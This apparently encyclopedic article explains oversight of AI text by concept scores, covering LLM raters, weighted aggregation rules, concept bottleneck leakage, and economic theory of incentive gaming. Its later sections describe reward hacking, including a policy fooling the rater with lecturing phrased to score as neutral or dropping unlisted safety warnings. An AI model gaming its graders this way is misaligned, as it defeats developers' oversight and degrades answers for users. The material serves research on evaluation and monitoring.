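# Oversight by concept scores: language models that rate named concepts and fixed rules that combine the ratings

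## How a concept-scoring rule works

Oversight by concept scores is a method for judging text that an AI system has written. People list properties that they can name and check, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgmental". A language model rates the text on each property, and a short formula that anyone can read turns the ratings into a verdict or a reward for training. AI systems write far more than people can read, so developers use other language models to do much of the reading. The simplest approach is to ask the model for one overall grade. Concept scoring breaks that grade into parts, so a person who disagrees with it can identify which part they think is wrong.

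Research on this design focuses on three questions: how much accuracy a verdict loses when it is based only on ratings of a few named concepts, whether the ratings carry information beyond what the concept names describe, and what happens once developers train a model to get high ratings.

### The list, the rater and the rule

A concept here is a property of a text that people have named and can check. The rater, also called a judge, a grader or a verifier, is the language model that scores each concept. A concept score is the rater's number or yes/no answer for one concept. The aggregation rule, usually a weighted sum, combines the scores into a single result.

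Suppose an AI assistant has declined a dangerous request, and its developers want clear, polite refusals that do not lecture the user. They give "apology" a weight of +1, "refuses" +2 and "judgmental" −3. The rater scores the refusal, and a human reviewer later reads it and thinks one of the scores is wrong.

| Concept | Weight | Rater's score | Contribution | Score after review | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
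| Apology | +1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Refuses | +2 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Judgmental | −3 | 0.7 | −2.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| **Total** | | | **0.7** | | **2.5** |

The first total is low because one concept lowered it by 2.1 points. The reviewer finds the refusal a little stiff but hardly judgmental, lowers the rating from 0.7 to 0.1, and runs the rule again. The total rises by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the developers accept any refusal that scores above 1, this correction changes the verdict from rejection to acceptance.

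A reviewer can check whether the list names the right concepts, whether −3 is a fair weight for a judgmental tone, and whether 0.7 is a fair score for this particular text, but not how the rater arrived at 0.7. The rater is a large neural network, and its score may reflect the tone of the refusal, its length, the topic of the request or something nobody has thought of. Some raters, such as those in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), return a verdict and an explanation for each item. A reviewer can check the explanation against the text, but it comes from the same model and may not describe what produced the verdict.

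The rule also determines how far strengths can make up for faults. With a weighted sum they can, so a refusal with a good apology can still score well even if it is somewhat condescending. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which tests ways of splitting a broad requirement into narrower ones, combines the narrower scores with a "soft-min", a smooth formula that stays close to the lowest score, so one bad score is enough to make the overall result low.

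People can use one list of concepts for every text or write a new list for each task. A weighted list for a single task or prompt is a rubric, and each item on it is a criterion. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research practical questions and write reports, has a typical current rubric. Annotators give each criterion a weight, and the rater marks it pass or fail. The report's score is the total weight of the criteria it passed divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A report that passes criteria weighted 3 and 2 and fails one weighted 1 scores 5/6.

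### Getting a score out of a language model

The most direct way to get a score is to ask for a number. In *PReMISE* (2026), three language models each wrote a whole number from 0 to 10 for every item on a list of scoring standards, across 500 pairs of responses. Another way is to ask a yes/no question, as *LifeSearch* does, which gives a hard score. The remaining way is to record the probability of "yes" when asking such a question, which gives a soft score.

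That probability comes from the model's logits, the numbers it computes for every word or word fragment it could write next. Software can convert the logits for "Yes" and "No" into probabilities that sum to one. If the logit for "Yes" exceeds the logit for "No" by 2, the probability of "Yes" is e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88. A developer needs access to the logits to calculate this.

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wanted to find the five rules, from a list of 100 safety rules, on which two responses to the same prompt differed most. They first asked Llama3-70B, a model from 2024, to write a score between 0 and 1, but it usually wrote 0, 0.5 or 1. With only those three values, two responses can differ on a rule only by 0, 0.5 or 1, so many rules tie and the choice of the top five becomes arbitrary. They switched to using the probability of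 "Yes" as the score, which broke the ties.

When a rule had no bearing on the conversation (animal protection, say, in an exchange about cybercrime), the forced choice between "Yes" and "No" made the probability of "Yes" fluctuate. Li and colleagues therefore added a third answer, "Irrelevant", and defined the score as the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No", which ranges from −1 to 1. In one of their cases, a user asks for replies in the voice of Chandler, the sarcastic character from *Friends*. On the rule against judgmental or condemning language, the scores of a friendly reply and a sarcastic one differed by 1.61, out of a possible 2.

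A finer scale does not necessarily mean finer judgment. In another case, Li and colleagues compare two lists of ideas for short videos about pets. The rule on "privacy-preserving practices" separated the lists by 0.53 and made the top five, although neither list deals with privacy. A reader can see that the score is odd but can't tell from it what the model had picked up. The case for using probabilities is also narrow, because Li and colleagues report coarse written scores as an observation about one model, without counts, and they needed a way to rank differences.

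Developers must also choose whether to ask the rater about one concept at a time or all of them at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tries both and treats separate questions as the primary method because they are meant to limit halo, the correlation among a rater's scores that comes from its overall impression rather than from the text. *Prosa* (2026), an evaluation of language models on real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, makes a broader case for separate verdicts. It argues that judging one criterion is easier than giving an overall score, which requires the rater to combine many considerations into one number. Combining them hides the reasoning and makes the result harder to reproduce, and only a strong rater can do it reliably.

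### Concept bottleneck models

Machine learning used the same structure before language models could act as raters. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from its input, then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes this as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into a list of concept values and f turns that list into the predicted answer ŷ. One model in the paper graded knee arthritis from x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another distinguished 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. People had labelled the training images with both the concepts and the right answer.

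Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two functions:

- **Independent training.** The function f learns from the true concept values that people recorded, and g learns separately to predict those values. They meet only in use, when f has to work with g's predictions, mistakes included.
- **Sequential training.** The function g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adapt to the mistakes g tends to make.
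- **Joint training.** Both learn together, and training minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. As it grows, joint training approaches sequential training; as it shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts.

Joint training lets the predicted concepts drift from their true values whenever this improves the answer. On the bird task, it came closer to an ordinary network's accuracy than the other two schemes did. But a score that has drifted may no longer measure the concept it is named after. Leakage is information about the final answer that a concept score carries beyond what the concept's true value carries. Sequential training also allows leakage, because for yes/no concepts Koh and colleagues passed g's raw logits to f in both sequential and joint training, and a logit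 can carry more information than a yes or a no.

Developers usually prompt a language-model rater with the name of a concept instead of training it on labelled examples, so g is fixed from the start. If they also set the weights by hand, neither function has adapted to the other, and the arrangement is closest to independent training. If they fit the weights to the rater's own scores, they are doing sequential training. The form of f also matters for oversight, because a bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends only on the concepts, but a person may still be unable to see how. In the bird model, f was a single linear layer, which amounts to a set of weighted sums, but in the x-ray model it was a small three-layer neural network.

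The reviewer's change from 0.7 to 0.1 in the refusal example is an intervention, which means that a person corrects a concept score and runs the rule again. In Koh and colleagues' example, a radiologist sees that the model mistook an image artefact for a bone spur, corrects that value and gets a new grade. The edit works because the model computes the grade only from the concepts. They contrast this with two similar designs. In one, the network predicts the concepts and the answer in parallel, so editing a concept doesn't change the answer. In the other, it predicts the answer from both the concepts and the image, so the image still influences the answer after an edit.

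An intervention changes the concept value the model uses, and it can help even if the concept doesn't cause the outcome. Koh and colleagues imagine that arthritis is correlated with swelling but not caused by it. Correcting the model's estimate of the swelling can still improve its grade, because swelling remains good evidence. However, the predicted concept must match the real one. Suppose the "judgmental" score actually tracks the length of a refusal, and developers fitted its weight to those scores. If a reviewer then enters the true value for "judgmental", the formula multiplies it by a weight fitted to refusal length, and the new total may be no better than the old.

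### When the score becomes a reward

Besides judging finished text, developers can use the rule's total as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes many answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI built 21 safety rules into this process in 2024.

Li and colleagues use the scores to train the policy less directly. They average each response's scores on the five selected rules and label the response with the higher average as the better one. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these labels. The policy maximises this network's reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Anyone can read the average behind each label, but the reward comes from a network that has learned to imitate the average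 and cannot be read in the same way.

Training pushes a policy toward whatever raises its measured reward. Reward hacking occurs when that reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. With the refusal rule above, a policy might pad every answer with apologies, or settle on a phrasing that people find condescending but the rater scores as neutral. A rule that judges a fixed set of texts well may do worse as a reward, because the policy adapts its outputs to the rule during training.

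### Expert ratings and simple formulas

The idea of having a judge rate the parts and a formula combine the ratings comes from psychologists who compared expert judgment with statistics. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. Pathologists rated patients' biopsy slides on nine dimensions that they considered relevant, then gave an overall rating of severity. Across 193 patients, the correlations between the overall ratings and survival time were close to zero, and some were in the wrong direction. A statistical formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings did predict survival, modestly, so those ratings contained useful information that the overall ratings had lost.

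Einhorn's formula took its weights from data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked how much the weights matter. He calls a linear formula "proper" if its weights are the statistically best ones and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition, chance or a decision to weight everything equally. He gathers five comparisons, all reported as correlations between prediction and outcome. In each, the variables are first put on a common scale and given signs so that higher values predict higher outcomes.

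| What people predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses under a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

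Equal weights beat the average judge in every comparison, and even random weights never did worse than the average judge. The comparison on faculty ratings uses little data, since Dawes had the admissions committee's scores for only 23 of the 111 students. But one weak study is unlikely to explain the pattern. In 2020, *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, by Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, still described the advantage of formulas as robust, reporting that they match or beat overall judgment but that practitioners seldom use them.

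Dawes's explanation is that people, especially experts, are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. The weights can be crude because different weightings of the same variables mostly produce similar scores. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per variable before they outperform crude ones. In a concept rule, therefore, the list of concepts and their signs matter most, and weights such as +1, +2 and −3 need not be exactly right.

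Separating ratings from weights can also help people reach a decision when they disagree about values, as it did in Denver. In 1974 the police there wanted a new bullet, civil liberties groups objected, and both sides argued over particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman, whose work Dawes describes, got the policymakers to name what they cared about: stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three dimensions without deciding how much each should count. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. The formula selected a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. In oversight by concept scores, the rater does the job of the ballistics experts, and people still decide what matters and how much.

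It is less certain how far the old results apply to language models, because they concern people. A language model may be better than an admissions committee at combining evidence, or worse at coding it. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, also points out that formulas have the advantage under particular conditions: few possible outcomes, data that a machine can read, and evaluation only on average. A verdict of "accept" or "reject" meets the first condition, and the rater's scores are an attempt to meet the second. The third is a concern when the rule is meant to catch rare and serious failures, because a rule can perform very well on average and still miss them.

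Dawes and colleagues found exceptions in medicine that suggest another limit. Doctors who had examined patients in person sometimes did better than a formula, possibly because they had noticed things the formula had no variable for. Similarly, a rater reads the whole text, while the rule uses only the listed concepts. But extra information isn't always enough to outperform a formula, since Einhorn's pathologists saw the whole slide and the formula still did better.

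Dawes and colleagues also report that in the few settings where researchers showed people a formula's answer and let them try to improve on it, the people did worse than the formula alone. One experiment told participants, correctly, that a simple rule about team standings picks baseball's most valuable player 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball scored lower than those who knew little, apparently because they departed from the rule more often, and both groups scored below 70%. These participants were overriding the final answer, whereas a reviewer who corrects a concept score changes an input and leaves the adding to the rule. The reviewer therefore does the part of the task that people in these studies did well.

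## What theory says about accuracy and leakage

A rule that combines concept scores ignores everything in a text that the scores do not reflect. The accuracy lost depends on how much the ignored part would have helped with the verdict, which information theory can quantify. The same quantity limits how much the scores can leak.

### The accuracy limit

Let X be the text, Y the correct verdict on it, and C the true values of the listed concepts. Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

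Suppose half of an assistant's replies are harmful, so the verdict on a random reply has one bit of uncertainty. The only concept on the list is "refuses", which holds for half the replies. If 90% of refusals are harmless and 90% of other replies are harmful, knowing whether a reply is a refusal leaves 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. The mutual information between concept and verdict, I(C;Y), is therefore 0.53 bits. If a careful reader of the whole text can always tell whether it is harmful, the mutual information between text and verdict, I(X;Y), is 1 bit. The remaining 0.47 bits are I(Y;X|C), the information that the text gives about the verdict to someone who already knows the concept's value.

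When I(Y;X|C) is above zero, a rule that uses only C cannot in general match one that uses X. In this example, the best rule based on the concept errs on 10% of replies, while the best rule based on the text errs on none. A rule based on concepts can never beat the best rule based on the text, because anyone who has the text can work out the concepts and apply the same rule to them. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) proves a general version of this result for any loss function. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn the idea into a completeness score, the share of the available information about the verdict that the concepts capture. The score is 0.53 in this example and would be 1 if the concepts captured all of that information.

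The size of the loss is harder to determine. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) gives an upper bound. When a verdict is either right or wrong, the extra error rate is at most √(I(Y;X|C)/2), with the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the example, the bound is 40 percentage points, four times the actual loss.

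In other cases the bound is nearly tight. Suppose two types of reply are equally common, 55% of one and 45% of the other are harmful, and a list of concepts cannot tell them apart. Merging them destroys only about 0.007 bits but raises the lowest possible error rate from 45% to 50%, which is almost the largest increase the bound allows. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) likewise calculates that a merger that adds δ to the error rate can destroy as little as about 2δ² of information. If the harm rates are instead 90% and 60%, merging the types destroys about 0.09 bits, more than ten times as much, but does not reduce accuracy, because the best verdict on both was already "harmful". So a small loss of information does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy, and losing more may be harmless if only a yes/no verdict is needed. It would still matter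 for a graded reward, which ought to separate a 60% risk from a 90% one.

When the scores contain only the true values of the concepts, an incomplete list of concepts limits how accurate the rule can be, whatever weights it uses. But these results compare the best possible use of the concepts with the best possible use of the text. A real rater asked for one overall grade may fall far short of the best use of the text, as Einhorn's pathologists did with their slides. The theory therefore does not imply that a concept rule will be less accurate than an overall grade in practice.

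### Defining leakage

Often they contain more. Write Ĉ for the scores that the rater actually gives. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out the usual formal definitions:

- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). The scores carry more information about the verdict than the true concept values do.
- **Leakage between concepts:** I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). The score for concept i carries more information about concept j than the true value of concept i does.

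If a rater gives lower "apology" scores to judgmental replies, for instance, the "apology" score helps predict whether a reply is judgmental, even when the two properties are unrelated in the texts. A halo effect would produce this pattern. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept models, measures leakage between concepts slightly differently, by comparing two predicted concepts.

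Comparing the totals I(Ĉ;Y) and I(C;Y) can miss leakage when the rater is also bad at measuring the concept. For example, an "apology" score might ignore apologies and track the length of the reply. If length happens to predict the verdict exactly as well as a real apology would, the two totals are equal and the comparison shows no leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information the scores add about the verdict when the true concept values are already known. This definition would normally detect the leakage in the example, because length usually adds information about the verdict beyond whether the reply contains an apology.

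*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same formula but describes leakage as what soft scores add to hard ones. If C stands for the rater's own yes/no answers, the formula cannot detect a leak in those answers, so a rater that marks every long refusal "judgmental" would pass. For oversight, the true values are the better reference, although people must label some texts to obtain them.

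### Two near-synonyms

A small example shows how scores can leak while every concept is scored correctly. A developer lists "apology" and "regret", which nearly always occur together. The rater scores four equally common types of reply:

| Reply | Apology | Regret | 10 × (apology − regret) | Both scores cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologetic, harmful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | yes, yes |
| Apologetic, harmless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | yes, yes |
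| No apology, harmful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | no, no |
| No apology, harmless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | no, no |

At a threshold of 0.5, the rater is right about both concepts in all four cases. Half of the apologetic replies are harmful, as are half of the others, so the true values give no information about harm and I(C;Y) is zero. But ten times the difference between the scores equals 1 exactly when the reply is harmful, so I(Ĉ;Y) is one bit, the maximum.

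The formula that extracts this signal is a weighted sum with weights of +10 and −10, and it is as easy to read as any other. A reviewer might wonder why apology counts in favour of harm and regret counts against it, but can't tell from the weights that the rule detects harm through a quirk in the rater. Checking the scores one at a time won't turn up any mistakes either.

Havasi and colleagues describe an earlier example of the same kind of leakage. An animal classifier scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, but a model that compares the two scores can still tell the animals apart.

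Thresholding turns both 0.9 and 0.8 into "yes", so the difference is zero in every row and the rule can no longer distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the most these two concepts can support without the leaked signal.

### How leakage hides an incomplete list

The soft scores had masked the drop to 50%, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a list of concepts is adequate.

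A rater that sees only the text cannot put information into its scores that the text lacks, so the information about the verdict that the scores add to the true concept values, I(Y;Ĉ|C), cannot exceed what the text adds to them, I(Y;X|C). Leakage about the verdict is limited to information that the concepts miss. If the concept list is complete, the scores together add nothing about the verdict to the true values, although one concept's score can still carry information about another concept.

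In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used a task with three independent quantities, each positive half the time. The answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. The researchers gave a model concepts for only two of the quantities. If both are positive the answer is yes, and if both are negative it is no. In the remaining half of cases the two differ, so the answer depends on the missing third and is equally likely to be yes or no. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, the best possible from those values. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half.) The concept model with soft scores, whose two parts were trained together, reached 0.999, about what a model given all three quantities could reach.

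Joint training rewarded that model for encoding the third quantity in its scores, but leakage can happen without such a reward. Mahinpei and colleagues also trained a concept predictor to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither, and only afterwards trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using those two scores. The true concept values were always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. Their explanation is that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and that distance varies with what the image looks like. A three and a six can therefore get different scores for "four", even though neither is a four.

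This second experiment is closer to the case of a prompted language model, which nobody has trained on the developer's verdicts. The probability the model gives to "Yes" can vary with a text's subject or tone even when the answer is plainly no, as when the privacy rule separated two lists of pet videos. If developers fit weights to the scores, the fitted weights will use any of this variation that predicts the verdict. Weights set by hand are not tuned to use it, but it can still affect the total. With a weight of +1 on each synonym, for example, the harmful apology scores 1.7 and the harmless one 1.6.

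### Hard scores and capacity

Soft scores leak more easily than hard ones because they can carry more information. Ten hard scores, each 0 or 1, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so they carry at most 10 bits. A soft score with two decimals can take 101 values between 0.00 and 1.00, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits, and ten of them carry at most about 66.6 bits.

These are upper limits, and ten hard scores can easily carry a yes/no verdict, which needs only one bit. But hard scores can leak only if some of them are wrong, because a score that always equals the true value of its concept adds no information to that value. A person can find wrong scores by checking them against the text.

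The errors may be rare, however. Suppose half of all replies are harmful, and the rater gets one answer in ten wrong on every harmful reply and none wrong on the rest, with its errors spread evenly over the concepts. Each concept is then right 95% of the time, which most developers would accept. But anyone who knew the true values could identify every harmful reply from the errors. The aggregation rule doesn't have the true values, but it can detect an error when two answers that should agree, such as those for "apology" and "regret", differ. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together capture more about a set of digit images than one would expect. They conclude that hard scores don't fully prevent leakage.

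Thresholding discards legitimate uncertainty along with the leaked information, since a borderline apology and a clear one both become "yes". Havasi and colleagues also point out that hard concept models usually predict each concept separately, so they may assign both "fur" and "scales" to one animal, whereas a rule that uses soft scores can learn that the two exclude each other. Their remedy is to predict the concepts in sequence, each based on the earlier answers. This need not reintroduce leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of leakage in a model that represents dependencies between concepts, and strong leakage in one that uses continuous concept activations.

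### The missing bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the standard way of training these models, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the extreme case, a single score could encode the entire input and still meet the training objective, provided the concept can be recovered from it.

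In their terms, training raises I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ), where Zⱼ is the model's internal value for concept j, but does not constrain I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ). A true bottleneck would keep the second quantity at zero, so two inputs with the same concept value would always get the same distribution of scores. The model in the synonym example is not a true bottleneck, because it gives two apologetic replies different scores, 0.9 and 0.8. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that trains each Zⱼ to be predictable from its concept alone.

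To test the idea, they withheld some task-relevant properties from the list of concepts and measured how much the scores still revealed about those properties. The table compares an ordinary network, a standard concept bottleneck model and their version with the strongest penalty. "Withheld information" is the share of uncertainty about the withheld properties that the scores remove, beyond what the listed concepts remove.

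| Image task | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: strict | Withheld information: standard | Withheld information: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape (MPI3D) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Object shape (Shapes3D) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
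| Animal class (AwA2) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

On the two shape tasks, every concept model predicted the listed concepts perfectly. The standard model looked flawless, but nearly all its success depended on information outside the list. The sequential model of Havasi and colleagues, which passes on yes/no values, scored only 24.2% on MPI3D, so accuracy can also collapse without the new penalty. Even a little leakage can keep accuracy high when the list is bad. With a weak penalty, leakage on MPI3D fell from 28.1% to 10.7%, and accuracy was still 92.7%.

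On the other three tasks, the strict version scored only two to four points lower than the standard one. On CIFAR-10 it barely reduced the withheld information, so its accuracy there does not cleanly measure what the listed concepts can do on their own. The shape tasks show how large the hidden loss can get, but not how large it usually is, because Almudévar and colleagues designed them so that the listed concepts were poor predictors. The argument about training does not depend on these numbers, and a version of it applies to prompted raters, because a prompt does not penalize outside information either.

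### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concept models leak but disputes that this is always bad. In practice, concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task needs. With an incomplete list, a model with no leakage cannot be accurate, and people will not use an inaccurate model. He therefore proposes controlling leakage rather than eliminating it.

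He calls leakage "benign" when one can split each concept's representation into a part that expresses the concept and a residual, R, and two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residuals supply everything relevant that the concepts leave out.
- **Localisation:** each concept's information about the verdict sits in its own part, which is the part that an intervention changes.

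To get sufficiency, developers add a training term that penalises the model's task error when true values replace all the predicted concepts. If these interventions leave R alone, the lowest error the model can reach (measured as log loss) is the uncertainty about Y given C and R, which equals the uncertainty given C alone minus I(Y;R|C). Training cannot change the uncertainty given C alone, so it can reduce the error only by putting more useful information into R. Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it emerges because networks favour simple solutions.

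His main experiment uses the bird task with 22 of its 112 concepts. A model without leakage, trained independently on true concept values, identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model, which had 500 extra unlabelled values alongside the 22 concepts and was trained with the new term, identified 73.3%. It predicted the concepts about as well (an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%) and improved more when people corrected its concept predictions. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 that matched between two leak-free models started from different random seeds. When the second model was trained without the new term, only 2.0 matched.

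This is good evidence that leakage doesn't necessarily ruin interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also shows that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete, and that the new term makes them respond again. So the type of leakage matters as well as the amount.

### Does the defence carry over to auditing?

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage when the aim is to predict the right answer. An auditor also needs to know what the answer was based on, and may want only the listed concepts to determine it, so leakage can defeat the auditor's purpose even when it improves accuracy.

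He concedes that people cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but replies that the same is true of any model with an incomplete list. An auditor would distinguish explaining the model's verdict from explaining the correct answer. With accurate hard scores and a readable rule, a person can fully reconstruct the verdict, however poor the list. A poor list fails to explain the correct answer when it differs from the verdict. The leak-free bird model was wrong more than half the time, but its concepts and weights explained each mistake. Given the gap in accuracy, the leaky model must have given a different answer on at least a quarter of the birds, and the 22 named concepts do not explain why. The overlap among the five largest weights does not resolve this, because 500 smaller weights can have a large combined effect.

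The benign kind of leakage also requires a residual that survives an intervention, and a rater that gives one number per concept has nowhere separate to store that residual. In the example with two synonyms, a rule might call a reply harmful when ten times the difference between the scores is above 0.5. A reviewer looks at the harmless apology, scored 0.8 and 0.8, and raises "apology" to its true value of 1. The difference becomes 0.2, and ten times that is 2, so the rule now wrongly calls the reply harmful. If the reviewer instead corrects both scores of the harmful apology to their true value of 1, the difference drops to 0 and the rule wrongly passes it. Almudévar and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in trained models, where correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error.

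Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the defence also leaves a gap on safety. He thinks it is legitimate to worry about shortcuts, where a model relies on a coincidental pattern in its data, but he sets the worry aside because shortcuts affect all neural networks. He also notes that leakage can badly damage interventions when the data change. An auditor cannot set these problems aside, because the texts that matter most may be unlike the ones developers used to fit the rule.

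Part of the defence of leakage still holds. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and banning leakage will not add the missing concepts. A concept rule with an accuracy of 47.6% would be of little use to an auditor, however transparent it was. If the rule needs information beyond the named concepts, it is safer to keep that information separate. Havasi and colleagues do this with a "side channel", a set of unnamed yes/no values next to the concepts. Users can include it when accuracy matters most, or average it out when the named concepts must fully explain the verdict. In oversight by concept scores, the equivalent would be a separate item for the rater's overall impression, with its own visible weight. This would bring back some of the opacity that the design was meant to remove, but a reviewer could see how much the item contributed and run the rule without it.

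Leakage can also help people improve the list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend comparing how well soft and hard scores predict the answer. If the soft scores do much better, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse, and experts can look for the extra property that the soft scores encoded and name it.

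## What theory says about gaming a known scoring rule

The results on accuracy and leakage concern texts that already exist, but a rule that sets a reward also changes which texts get written. Economists studied this problem in pay contracts long before language models existed, and most of the theory below comes from or builds on their work.

### Paying for the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the paper's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and attending to one makes it harder to attend to the others. Higher pay for one task therefore draws effort away from the rest. The case for paying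 by results at all weakens as those other tasks become harder to measure.

In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and careless work is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to focus only on punctuality, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. This conclusion assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and that the tasks compete for attention. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, for example, rewarding the first would help the second.

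Competition can also distort how a policy divides its effort between two concepts that a rule does measure. Suppose a rule gives truth a weight of 3 and added content a weight of 1. Each point of truth takes the policy 2 units of effort, and each point of content takes 0.5. A unit of effort then adds 3/2 = 1.5 to the score if it goes into truth and 1/0.5 = 2 if it goes into content. With 10 units of effort, the policy can score 15 from 5 points of truth or 20 from 20 points of content, so it puts all its effort into content even though truth has three times the weight.

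Whether this is a failure depends on what the developers meant by the weights. With these weights, three points of content make up for one missing point of truth. Developers who gave truth a weight of 3 because it matters more probably did not consider a reply with 20 points of content and no truth.

The weights also need to be more precise here than in Dawes's comparisons, where crude ones were good enough. In this example, the policy puts all its effort into content when the truth weight is 3.9 and all of it into truth when the weight is 4.1. The switch is abrupt because each additional point takes the same effort as the last. If each point took more effort than the last, the policy would divide its effort, but the division would still depend on the effort required as well as the weights.

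Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can restrict a competing activity instead of paying more for the neglected one. If the developers give no credit for content beyond 4 points, the policy spends 2 units reaching that limit and the other 8 on truth. It ends with 4 points of each.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI systems. In their model, a finite computing budget replaces the worker's dislike of effort, and the policy behaves as if it were maximising a blend of the measured reward and the developers' true objective. They prove that the policy puts less effort into a quality outside the evaluation than an ideal policy with the same budget would. That quality may still improve during training, because the shortfall they present as inevitable is relative to the ideal policy. They also assume that effort on one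 quality improves only that quality, which rules out the helpful case in which rewarding one task makes another easier.

### Three routes to a high score

Consider a policy whose refusals lose points for being judgmental. It can raise its score in three ways:

- **Doing what the concept means.** The policy stops lecturing people.
- **Fooling the rater.** It goes on lecturing, in wording that the rater scores as neutral.
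- **Sacrificing something unlisted.** It drops its warning about the danger, because warnings tend to sound judgmental. The refusal really is less judgmental, and also less useful.

*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) counts changing a feature as improvement if it causes a change in the person's real qualification, and as gaming if it changes only the score. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, list two kinds of gaming. Some workers exploit the rules of classification to look better than they are, and some shift effort from valuable activities to measurable ones.

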